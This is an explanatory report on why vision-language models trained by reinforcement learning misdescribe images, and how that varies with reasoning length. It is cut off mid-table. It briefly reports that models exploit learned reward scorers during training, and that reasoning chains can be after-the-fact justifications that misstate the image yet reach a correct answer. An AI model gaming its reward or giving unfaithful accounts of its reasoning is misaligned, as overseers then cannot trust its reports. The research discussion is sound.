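# Longer reasoning and visual hallucination in vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning

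## How do these models reason about images, and what counts as a visual hallucination?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Since early 2025, developers have trained many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer, mostly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The trained models do better on hard problems, such as geometry questions with a diagram. But several research groups have found that they also misdescribe images more often than the models they started from, and that this happens more as the reasoning gets longer. These errors are usually called visual hallucinations.

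Most of the controlled evidence comes from small open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, that various groups built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family. It's unclear how much of this evidence applies to larger models or other families. Here, the base model is the model before reasoning training, usually Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, and the reasoning-trained model is the model after it. The reasoning chain is the text between the question and the final answer.

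### From pixels to tokens

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. An image must be converted to the same form before the model can use it. Alibaba's Qwen Team describes the procedure in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The software first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. A vision encoder then cuts it into patches 14 pixels square and computes a list of features for each patch. A small network called the merger combines the features of four neighbouring patches into one list the same length as a text embedding (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model). Each image token therefore represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for long inputs, gives the number of tokens as height × width / (14 × 14 × 4), so an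 image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens.

These vectors then enter the language model's input like the embedding of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026), so the model has no separate channel for images. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a later family that keeps the same three parts but uses coarser tokens (784 for the same picture). This family also adds features from inside the encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

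The model writes its chain one token at a time. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, express this as a draw from a probability distribution:

y_t ∼ p( · | v, q, y_1, …, y_(t−1) )

Here v is the image, q is the question, and y_1 to y_(t−1) are the tokens the model has already written. The probability of each next token depends on all three. The image input stays the same while the model's text grows. If the second sentence of the reasoning chain describes the image incorrectly, the third is conditioned on both the image and the incorrect description, and the model may follow either.

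"Long" reasoning is fairly short in much of this work. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the reasoning of nine reasoning-trained models averaged about 90 to 188 tokens on questions about what an image shows, and about 262 to 473 on reasoning problems. A typical chain of reasoning therefore uses fewer tokens than one large image.

### Two training routes

Both common routes follow work on text-only models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The developers skipped the usual training on written solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew longer without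 any instruction to do so. The responses were also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning before applying reinforcement learning, followed by further rounds of both.

Developers of vision-language models have copied both recipes. In the RL-only route, reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model; Liu and colleagues place Ocean-R1, ThinkLite-VL and MM-Eureka in this group. In the SFT+RL route, supervised fine-tuning first trains the base model to reproduce written reasoning chains token by token, and reinforcement learning follows. R1-OneVision and OpenVLThinker took this route. A survey by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *From Perception to Reasoning*, lists 155,000 example chains for R1-OneVision and 200,000 for another model, Vision-R1. The survey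 likens supervised fine-tuning to copying an expert's behaviour, which transfers the form of the reasoning more reliably than the grounds for it. A model can therefore pick up phrases like "looking closely at the picture" from the examples whether or not they accompany accurate descriptions of the image.

Some developers stop after supervised fine-tuning, and others add further stages. The thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, for instance, were fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning, then trained on the outputs of stronger models, then trained with reinforcement learning. When a model has gone through several stages, it's hard to attribute a change in its behaviour to any one of them.

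### What the reward measures

The usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the current model samples a group of G responses, and each response i gets a reward R_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To limit each update, the training objective gives no further benefit for shifting a token's probability beyond a set amount, and it penalizes moving far from a reference copy of the model.

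Suppose the model samples five responses, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two are correct, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to +2. If all five are correct, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose responses are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this bias and proposals to remove the division.

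The reward is usually simple. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it was the sum of an accuracy reward, which compares the final answer with the known correct one, and a format reward, which checks that the response puts its reasoning between the prescribed markers. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou et al., 2025) describes the same pair as widely used for vision-language models. This outcome reward does not assess the content of the reasoning, including what it says about the image.

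Under outcome supervision, *DeepSeekMath* also assigns the same advantage to every token of a response, so a false sentence in a response that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the true ones around it. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a second model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point onward. DeepSeek chose not to use such learned scorers for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. The simpler reward it used instead worked well for text-only mathematics.

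### What counts as a visual hallucination

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image contradicts or does not support. The statement can be about whether an object is present, what its attributes are, or how it relates to other objects, the three types that *VFaith* (2025) takes from earlier reviews. Misreadings and miscounts are also hallucinations. For example, Liu and colleagues show a model that counts four people as three. A report that a mug is full of coffee is a hallucination if the camera angle hides the inside, because the image doesn't support the report, even though it doesn't contradict it.

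Tian and colleagues sort model failures into perception errors, logical errors (bad arithmetic, invalid inferences, inconsistent steps) and knowledge errors (false beliefs about the world). Only perception errors are visual hallucinations as this report uses the term. Some authors define hallucination more broadly. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) also counts reasoning that strays from a sound line of inference. It attributes about 16% of 200 manually inspected cases to faulty perception, 20% to faulty reasoning and 10% to both. A hallucination rate under that definition can't be compared with one that covers only perception.

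The distinction also applies within a chain. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides chains into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which are inferences from earlier statements in the chain. Only perception steps can be faithful or unfaithful to the image.

In a constructed example, a photograph shows a table with three red mugs, two blue mugs and a green bowl, and the question is whether there are more red mugs than blue ones. A model writes the following chain and answers "yes".

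| Sentence in the chain | Type | Does the image support it? |
|---|---|---|
| There are three red mugs on the table. | Perception | Yes |
| Next to them is one blue mug. | Perception | No: there are two |
| The green object is a bowl. | Perception | Yes |
| A bowl is not a mug, so it does not affect the comparison. | Reasoning | Not applicable |
| Three is more than one. | Reasoning | Not applicable |
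| So there are more red mugs than blue mugs. | Reasoning | Not applicable |

An outcome reward would give this response full marks because the answer is correct, even though one of the three perception steps is false. If the question had been how many mugs there are in total, the same miscount would have produced "four" instead of "five", and the response would have received no accuracy reward. Whether a hallucination lowers the reward therefore depends on the question. A chain that counted three and two correctly but added them to get six would contain a logical error and no hallucination.

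Uppaal and colleagues show reasoning chains from ThinkLite-VL that misdescribe the image but still reach the correct option, and one that describes the image faithfully but then reasons to a wrong answer. They also suggest that the model may get its answer directly from its internal representation of the image and question. In that case, the written chain is a justification after the fact, and its errors need not affect the answer.

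Ma and colleagues found a much tighter link: in R1-OneVision-7B, the hallucination rates in the chain and in the answer had a correlation above 0.96. The two findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. Ma and colleagues' tests included requests to describe an image in detail, where the answer can repeat the chain's mistakes. Uppaal and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where many chains can end in the same letter. Final answers are therefore a reasonable guide to hallucination in detailed descriptions but a poor one in multiple-choice questions, and most benchmarks in this literature are closer to multiple choice.

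### The recurring benchmarks

Six sets of test questions come up again and again:

- MMVP asks multiple-choice questions about perception and comes from research on the visual shortcomings of multimodal models.
- HallusionBench targets errors that arise from language habits and from visual illusions. Liu and colleagues list it as open-ended while Uppaal and colleagues run it as multiple choice, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.
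- MMStar is a multiple-choice benchmark with high-resolution real-world images, which Tian and colleagues class as vision-intensive.
- MMHal-Bench poses open-ended questions about images. Liu and colleagues have GPT-4o grade such answers from 0 to 6 and treat anything below 3 as a hallucination.
- MathVista consists of mathematical problems in a visual context.
- MathVerse is also mathematical, and Tian and colleagues class it as reasoning-centric, with simple visual structures such as geometric figures.

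A wrong answer on MMVP is usually evidence of a perception error, because the questions require little besides perception. On MathVista or MathVerse, it could equally be the result of an algebra mistake.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of this subject tend to slide between three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that reasoning-trained models hallucinate more than their base models. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same images and questions before and after training. More hallucination after training would show that something in the training, or in writing out a chain of reasoning, causes the increase, but not which of the two.

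Another claim is that a given model hallucinates more when it reasons for longer. Testing this requires keeping the model the same while changing the length of its reasoning chain. The claim could also be true of models that never went through reinforcement learning, and there is some reason to think it is. Uppaal and colleagues cite work from 2023, before the current reasoning-trained models existed, in which hallucinations became more frequent as outputs grew longer. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lengthen the chain. Tian and colleagues cite a study by Xia and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on visual tasks made the reasoning shorter as accuracy improved. If a model trained like that hallucinated more than its base model, a longer chain couldn't be the reason.

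The most ambitious claim is that training with an outcome reward causes the extra hallucination. Establishing this requires training the same base model on the same data with different rewards and comparing the results. Comparing finished models from different groups can't establish it, because those models differ in their data and often in whether they also had supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues analyzed training data using public documentation of existing models, without controlled retraining, and they call the conclusions of that analysis observational.

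## Do reasoning-trained models misstate images more often than the models they were built from?

The most direct evidence that they do comes from Liu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), who gave eight reasoning-trained models and the matching Qwen2.5-VL base models five tests of perception. Two of the trained models have 3 billion parameters and six have 7 billion. MMVP, MMEvalPro and VMCBench are multiple-choice tests, while Bingo and MMHal-Bench have open-ended answers graded on a short numerical scale. The base model outscored every trained model of its size on all five tests.

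The table gives the scores for three of the tests, with the lowest and highest results among the trained models. Higher scores mean fewer hallucinations.

| Test | 3B base | Two trained 3B models | 7B base | Six trained 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP (%) | 36.0 | 24.0 to 28.7 | 47.3 | 43.0 to 47.0 |
| Bingo (grade) | 3.64 | 3.52 to 3.58 | 3.70 | 3.30 to 3.69 |
| MMHal-Bench (grade) | 3.33 | 2.27 to 2.78 | 3.50 | 3.00 to 3.30 |

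The trained models all scored lower than the base model, but the gaps vary a lot in size. The best 7B trained model came within 0.3 points of the base model on MMVP, about one question out of 300, and within 0.01 on Bingo. On MMEvalPro and VMCBench, the best trained model was about one point behind and the weakest was more than six points behind.

Eight models on five tests make forty comparisons, all of which use the scores of the same two base models. Anything that favoured those two, such as a prompt that happened to suit them, would have biased every comparison. Forty results in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence than forty independent results, which would be very unlikely to agree by chance.

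Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra hallucination comes from reasoning itself and not from model size, since it appears at both 3B and 7B. That seems too strong. On MMVP, the trained 3B models scored 7 to 12 points below their base, while the 7B models scored at most 4 points below theirs. The gap on MMHal-Bench also roughly halved from 3B to 7B. Training recipes could explain the narrowing as well as size, because different developers made these models, and those given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did worse than those trained with reinforcement learning alone. Either way, the gap changes too much between these two small sizes to support predictions about large models.

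The paper acknowledges that it tested only models built on Qwen2.5-VL, so its findings may not carry over to other architectures. The results are also only observational, because the study compared finished models.

### Two kinds of mistake

Liu and colleagues illustrate the gap with two examples. In the first, a beach photograph shows four people. The base model counts them correctly, but the trained model's chain describes three people and states that no one else is visible. This is a plain misreading of the image, and the rest of the chain builds on it.

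In the second example, the model is shown a photograph of an orange juice stall and asked whether there is a cup in the image. The trained model's reasoning first states that no cup is visible, then infers that a juice stall would need cups to serve the juice, and the model answers that there is one. In a similar case from the same paper, R1-OneVision is shown a photograph of a baseball game and infers that there is a ball because baseball is played with one. In these cases the model read the image adequately but overrode that reading with an inference about what such scenes usually contain, so a sharper vision encoder wouldn't have helped.

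In its chain for the juice stall example, the model also refers to bounding boxes and writes that none of the listed items "explicitly mention" cups, as if the input were a written list of what the picture contains. This wording could plausibly come from training data in which a text-only model wrote the worked solutions from image descriptions, though the authors don't trace it to any data.

The second kind of mistake also occurs outside the Qwen2.5-VL family. *FREAK* (2026), a benchmark of images with details that contradict common sense, includes reasoning chains in which Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model from another developer, identifies the odd detail, goes back and forth about it, retracts intermediate conclusions and still chooses the wrong option. *FREAK* takes this as a sign that the model picks up the visual information but gives it too little weight relative to its prior knowledge.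 Both papers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

### Scores that point both ways

Tian and colleagues also argue that long reasoning harms perception. But the benchmark scores they publish for three reasoning-trained 7B models and the Qwen2.5-VL-7B base model don't show a general decline:

| Model | HallusionBench | MMStar | V* | RealWorldQA |
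|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 50.0 | 54.9 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| R1-OneVision | 52.5 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 65.7 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 54.7 | 49.7 | 74.8 | 66.3 |
| Vision-R1 | 49.5 | 61.4 | 74.1 | 66.8 |

Two of the three trained models beat the base model on HallusionBench but fall below it on MMStar, and the third does the opposite. HallusionBench has 1,129 questions and MMStar has 1,500, so the differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance. VLAA-Thinker's loss of 5.2 points on MMStar and Vision-R1's gain of 6.5 are much less likely to be noise.

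All three trained models beat the base model in the last two columns, which doesn't fit the claim that trained models see less well. These columns show V*, which tests whether a model can find small details in high-resolution images, and RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. V* has only about 190 questions, so a lead of two or three points there is about four to six answers, but neither column suggests a loss. R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 were also among the eight models that trailed their base models on all five of Liu and colleagues' tests.

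Tian and colleagues also trained models with ordinary GRPO as a baseline for their own method. This gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison, since one group chose the data and the training settings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 50.0 to 53.2 on HallusionBench and from 54.9 to 58.9 on MMStar. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and stronger model, also improved on these vision-heavy tests, from 59.2 to 60.4 and from 67.3 to 68.3, but it improved more on the mathematical benchmark MathVerse, where it gained 4.7 points.

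### Why the results disagree

One reason is that these benchmarks measure different things. Tian and colleagues describe MMStar, unlike MMVP, as requiring advanced reasoning as well as close attention to the image. A model that misreads images slightly more often but reasons much better could lose points on MMVP and gain them on MMStar. An overall accuracy score can't separate the two effects, so a higher MMStar score is compatible with more visual hallucination. The V* results are harder to explain this way, because finding a small object takes little reasoning.

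A second problem is the source of the base models' scores. Tian and colleagues took most baseline scores from the papers that introduced the models or, failing that, from a public leaderboard. They ran the models themselves only when neither source had a score. Scores in the same column may therefore come from different prompts and scoring scripts.

*Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (Lin, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports an MMStar score of 63.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, nine points above Tian and colleagues' figure for the same model. That gap is larger than any difference between a trained model and its base in the table above. If 63.9 is the right baseline, Vision-R1's score of 61.4 is a loss of 2.5 points rather than a gain.

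In Lin and colleagues' table, the trained models barely differ from the base model on MMStar. OpenVLThinker scores 63.3, MM-Eureka 64.1, VL-Rethinker 64.9 and ThinkLite 65.0. On MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, the same four models beat the base by 4.3 to 5.7 points. OpenVLThinker, MM-Eureka and ThinkLite were also in Liu and colleagues' group of eight.

The way answers are scored can also bias a comparison. Multiple-choice scoring extracts a letter from the response and counts a response without a clear final choice as wrong, regardless of what it says about the image. A length limit has a similar effect. Lin and colleagues found that OpenVLThinker and VL-Rethinker did significantly worse than the base model on MMStar when limited to 100 tokens and did better only above about 250, so the choice of limit could change which model appears better.

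On tests with open answers, a judge model grades each answer, and the average grade isn't a hallucination rate. A fall in the average from 3.5 to 3.2 on MMHal-Bench could mean that more answers dropped below the threshold of 3, or that acceptable answers became somewhat worse. The judge may also treat long answers differently from short ones, since long answers contain more statements to find fault with. Liu and colleagues found the same ordering on the multiple-choice tests, so the judge can't fully explain their result.

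### Was the base model asked to reason too?

The most important confound is that a reasoning-trained model usually differs from its base model both in its training and in writing out its reasoning before it answers. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the base model answers in a sentence or two without any written reasoning. Separating the effects of these two differences requires testing each model with and without reasoning, but most comparisons include only two of these four conditions.

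Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, supply one of the missing conditions. Their benchmark has about 50,000 questions on 4,678 images, and it counts any wrong answer as a hallucination. There are four tasks:

- Relational Erasure removes an object from a scene where it normally belongs, such as the wheels of a skateboard, and asks about it.
- Counterfactual Attribute gives an object an unusual property, such as a squirrel with spiky quills.
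- Alteration Tracing asks what changed between two versions of an image.
- Dense Counting asks how many objects of one kind a crowded image contains.

The authors ran most models twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt to reason step by step. The table shows percentage accuracy for two Qwen models that aren't specialised for reasoning and for the Thinking version of the larger one, which always reasons.

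| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, standard | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step by step | Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct, standard | Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct, step by step | Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational Erasure | 47.0 | 49.3 | 64.5 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| Counterfactual Attribute | 49.2 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 63.4 | 60.5 |
| Alteration Tracing | 54.0 | 41.9 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 78.7 |
| Dense Counting | 58.6 | 47.8 | 66.9 | 58.3 | 64.0 |
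| Average | 52.2 | 48.6 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 66.0 |

Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason lowered its average by 3.6 points with no change to its weights. The trained 7B models' deficits on MMVP are about as large. The benchmarks differ, so the figures can't be subtracted, but at least part of the gap Liu and colleagues found could come from writing out a chain of reasoning rather than from the training.

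Reasoning doesn't lower scores on every task or for every model. Of the models above, the 7B model and the 32B Instruct model did much better on Counterfactual Attribute when they reasoned. Zhou and colleagues designed that task to expose reliance on prior knowledge, the weakness that reasoning supposedly makes worse. In the later Qwen3.5 generation, the 9B model's overall score rose from 54.1% to 56.3% with step-by-step prompting, while the 27B model's fell from 63.4% to 60.4%.

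### Newer and larger models

Alibaba released Qwen3-VL in separate Instruct and Thinking versions, which makes it the natural choice for checking whether the gap appears in stronger models. The two versions had different post-training, and the Thinking version isn't simply the Instruct version with more training. A difference between them is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning training than a comparison of the same model before and after that training.

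On average, the 32B Thinking model in the table scores slightly higher than the Instruct model answering directly with a standard prompt, and five points higher than the Instruct model when both reason. The Thinking model is therefore no worse overall at this size, but it trails the directly answering Instruct model by 3.8 points on Relational Erasure and 2.9 on Dense Counting. These tasks ask whether an expected object is really there and how many objects there are, the same kinds of questions the trained models got wrong in the juice stall and beach examples. Most of the Thinking model's advantage comes from the other two tasks, which require more reasoning.

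*ReactBench* uses deliberately misleading questions, some of which assume that an object missing from the image is there. Its scores therefore reflect how well a model resists suggestion as well as how accurately it describes the image, and a test without misleading questions might give different results.

*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the Thinking versions. It studies what happens when a model re-examines an answer and can either consult the image again or rely on the text it has already written. On the paper's main score for this test, where higher is better, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking got 22.6% and the Instruct version got 44.9%. At 32B the gap was wider, with scores of 31.8% and 60.0%. For Kimi-VL the gap was only 4.4 points. An earlier study, VisualSwap, found a difference in the same direction. These results concern a narrower ability than describing an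 image correctly the first time. They suggest that a Thinking model is less likely than an Instruct model to correct a visual error when it re-examines its answer.

Errors may also be harder to detect in reasoning-trained models. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty about its final answer could predict hallucination in Qwen3-VL-8B. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same data, AUROC was 0.899 for the Instruct version and 0.492 for the Thinking version, whose confidence in its final answer was therefore no useful guide to whether that answer was hallucinated. The Thinking version's uncertainty within its reasoning chain was still informative, at 0.786. These results don't show that the Thinking version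 hallucinates more often, but a user who relies on its confidence in the final answer would catch fewer of its mistakes.

The remaining evidence on recent models is thinner. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) gives examples in which thinking mode led Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 to elaborate but wrong explanations of illusions. *MM-THEBench* (2026) scores individual reasoning steps and finds most of them free of hallucination in thinking models, with scores generally above 90. Models that reason only when prompted scored slightly higher, but the comparison isn't between paired versions of the same model. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 52.0 to 64.4, but the test measures spatial reasoning, so the gain doesn't show that the model described the images more accurately.

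All of these paired results come from open models. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic's Claude is *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), which tested models with thinking on and off. In its grid-world tests, thinking lowered the rate of perceptual errors from 3.7% to 1.7% in Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.8% to 1.1% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the overall error rate rose by half a percentage point in each. These perceptual errors were mistakes in reading text, because the models received lists of objects or grids drawn in typed characters, not images. The results show that thinking doesn't necessarily make a strong model worse at reading the information it is given, but they can't show whether Claude, or closed models like Gemini and GPT, misdescribe pictures more often when they reason.

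## How does accuracy change as a model reasons for longer?

When Liu and colleagues made reasoning-trained models reason for longer, accuracy first rose and then fell. This happened on both mathematical problems and questions about what an image shows, but accuracy on the image questions peaked at shorter lengths. These experiments compare each model only with itself, so they avoid most of the problems of comparing a trained model with its base model. However, every available way of changing the length of the reasoning also changes something else.

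### Why longer answers are wrong more often

The easiest way to study the effect of reasoning length is to collect a model's answers and check whether the longer ones are wrong more often. They often are, but this is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because harder questions tend to lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 10% of the easy questions wrong and 30% of the hard ones, however long its reasoning chain is. It writes long chains for 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones.

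| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains | 8 of 80 wrong | 6 of 20 wrong | 14 of 100 wrong |
| Long chains | 2 of 20 wrong | 24 of 80 wrong | 26 of 100 wrong |

Long chains end in a wrong answer almost twice as often as short ones, although length doesn't affect the error rate on any question. Suppose instead that a long chain lowers the error rate by five percentage points on both easy and hard questions. Long chains would then be wrong 21 times in 100, still well above the 14 in 100 for short chains. Longer reasoning can therefore correlate with more errors even when it makes errors less likely.

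Liu and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen with real data. On a mixed set of questions, all nine of their reasoning-trained models wrote chains about two and a half to four times as long for the reasoning problems as for the perception questions, and all nine were less accurate on the reasoning problems. If these answers were pooled, longer chains would be associated with more errors, even though longer chains helped on some of the reasoning benchmarks.

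Difficulty and length are only loosely linked. A survey of reasoning models, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites findings that models write disproportionately long chains for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. But even a loose link is enough to mislead, as in the example above, where a fifth of the easy questions got long chains and a fifth of the hard ones got short chains.

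*MM-THEBench* correlates relative chain length with the hallucination rate, separately for perception and reasoning, and finds weaker correlations in smaller models. It interprets this as a sign that smaller models reason more stably. The correlations could also be weaker because smaller models adjust the length of their chains less to the difficulty of the question.

A partial remedy is to look at questions that a model can answer without reasoning. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), a benchmark of spatial and functional understanding, examines questions that models got right without reasoning but wrong with it. The reasoning chains on these questions were longer than average, by 22% in an 8-billion-parameter model, 12% in a 32-billion one and 41% in a 235-billion one. Since the models had answered these questions correctly once, the questions can't all have been too hard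 for them. However, some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and a model may also write more when it is unsure.

Length can also be a proxy for some other property of the chain. *Don't Blink* (2026) tested whether a model's attention to the image was just another measure of chain length. The two were related, but when both were included in the same predictive model, attention mattered more than length in 10 of 18 tests. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied free-form answers and suggest that the context a longer answer builds up raises the risk of hallucination, rather than length itself.

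### Three ways to set the length

Researchers can separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty by giving the same model the same questions and changing how long it reasons. Liu and colleagues did this in three ways, testing five reasoning-trained models on six benchmarks that covered both reasoning and perception.

A **token budget** sets the maximum number of reasoning tokens in advance. It affects only the chains that would have exceeded it, so it mostly interrupts hard questions. The model must then answer from unfinished work, perhaps in the middle of a calculation. The first 100 tokens of a 400-token chain are not equivalent to a complete chain of 100 tokens, so low accuracy under a small budget may come from the interruption rather than the shortness. A budget also can't make a chain longer than the model would have written unprompted.

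**Appending "Wait".** The model reasons under a limit of 4,096 tokens. When it stops partway, Liu and colleagues add the word "Wait", and it continues. They call this test-time scaling, though other researchers use that term for any method of applying more computation to an answer. The models' normal reasoning chains averaged fewer than 500 tokens, so the extra text probably often followed reasoning that was already complete. "Wait" also usually comes before a correction, so it may lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

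A model prompted to check an image again may not actually do so. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested this with 800 pairs of similar images that have different correct answers. After the model had reasoned about one image, they swapped in the other, appended a phrase like "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking got 34.1% right, compared with 88.8% when it had no earlier reasoning to build on. Ten different wordings of the phrase gave similar results.

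In another version, all the earlier reasoning stayed in place, and a new message from the user asked the model to re-examine the image. The same model then got 85.4% right. The earlier text was equally long in both versions, so its length alone can't explain the failure.

Shi and colleagues also varied how much of the first chain they kept before the swap, from none to all. Accuracy fell steadily as they kept more. The drop may not be due to length alone, even though the question stayed the same. Longer excerpts also contained more false statements about the new image, and the complete chain ended in a wrong answer.

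**Steering.** Liu and colleagues' own method works on the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They call it latent state steering, and it has four steps:

1. Collect the model's responses to the benchmark questions and sort them into long and short ones.
2. At each layer ℓ, average the hidden states over the reasoning tokens of each response, then average these results over all long responses and over all short ones. This gives S_long(ℓ) and S_short(ℓ).
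3. Subtract one from the other to get a direction for that layer.
4. While the model generates a new response, add a multiple of this direction to its hidden states at every layer.

The last two steps are:

d(ℓ) = S_long(ℓ) − S_short(ℓ)

S_steered(ℓ) = S(ℓ) + α · d(ℓ), with α between −0.15 and 0.15

A positive α makes the chain longer, a negative α makes it shorter, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Steering doesn't cut off a sentence, as a cap does, or add words to the chain, as "Wait" does.

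The weakness of this method is that it derives the direction from long and short responses to different questions, and the long ones probably come mostly from harder questions. The direction may therefore encode difficulty, uncertainty, or the difference between a geometry diagram and a photograph. It may also encode position, since only long responses contain tokens from far into a chain. Adding the direction could make a model treat an easy question as a hard one, which might explain any loss of accuracy. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by sampling several responses to each question and subtracting the short ones from the long ones for that question.

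Steering could also lower accuracy regardless of length, because pushing a network's hidden states far enough in almost any direction damages its output. If that happened here, accuracy would be highest near α = 0 and fall on both sides, so a graph of accuracy against length would rise and then fall even if length had no effect on accuracy. Values of α up to 0.15 are fairly small, so the damage may not be large. Steering the model by the same amount in a random direction would show how large it is.

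### Accuracy rises, then falls

Liu and colleagues report that, with all three methods, accuracy is generally highest at moderate lengths and lower when chains are very short or very long. Their main graphs show results from steering, with chains of up to 600 tokens for reasoning tasks and 300 for perception tasks. Models did better on MathVista with fairly long chains, but did best on MMHal-Bench with short or moderate ones.

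More reasoning improved the models' answers about images up to a point that varied with the task, and accuracy fell only after that, so these models don't always hallucinate more the longer they reason. Tian and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in accuracy by stopping reasoning chains early, with a drop of more than 2% from the peak on MMStar and HallusionBench.

The agreement between the three methods is somewhat reassuring because they have different side effects. A cap can't damage hidden states, and steering doesn't interrupt a calculation. Only steering can trace both the rise and the fall in accuracy. A cap mainly tests chains shorter than the model's normal ones, and "Wait" tests only longer ones.

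Curves of this shape also aren't specific to images. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that studies consistently find that accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. The decline on visual benchmarks could therefore have the same causes as the decline on text problems, and need not mean that the model has lost track of the image. The earlier peak on perception tasks suggests this more strongly, but it also has a simple explanation. Deciding whether there is a cup in a photograph takes few steps, and once the model has taken them, further text can only leave the answer unchanged or make it wrong.

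Liu and colleagues also tested responses with no reasoning. In this condition, which they call Zerothink, the response keeps the structure of a reasoning block but has no real content in it. Accuracy on both reasoning and perception benchmarks fell below its level at normal reasoning lengths.

The comparison between trained and base models didn't test the trained model without reasoning, and Zerothink comes close to doing so. The models' answers about images got worse under Zerothink, though they should have improved if writing out a chain were the whole problem. Training may have changed the models in a way that persists when they don't reason. Or the empty block itself may have caused the drop, because these models learned to answer after a full chain and may handle an unfamiliar format badly. Liu and colleagues' result doesn't separate the two explanations.

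### A single score for both abilities

Reasoning and perception peak at different lengths, so testing a model at one length can be misleading. A short chain might give few hallucinations but poor reasoning, and a long chain the opposite, yet both could have the same average score. Liu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, RH-Bench, and a score, RH-AUC, which combines results from several lengths.

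RH-Bench has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing perception. The reasoning questions come from MathVision, MathVista, MMMU and ScienceQA, which cover mathematics, university subjects and school science. The perception questions come from MMHal-Bench, MMVP, HallusionBench and VMCBench. Multiple-choice scoring depends only on the chosen option. GPT-4o grades the open-ended answers. It checks reasoning answers against the correct ones and rates perception answers on the same 0-to-6 scale as for MMHal-Bench, with the cut-off at 3.

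For each length T, R_T is the model's accuracy on the reasoning half and H_T its accuracy on the perception half, so a higher H means fewer hallucinations. The researchers rescale both to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. They then sort the pairs from lowest to highest R and compute the area under the resulting curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (R_(i+1) − R_i) × (H_(i+1) + H_i) / 2

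The sum runs over neighbouring pairs in the sorted list. The following made-up model is tested at five lengths, with the scaling done on its own scores:

| Length | R (%) | H (%) | Scaled R | Scaled H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
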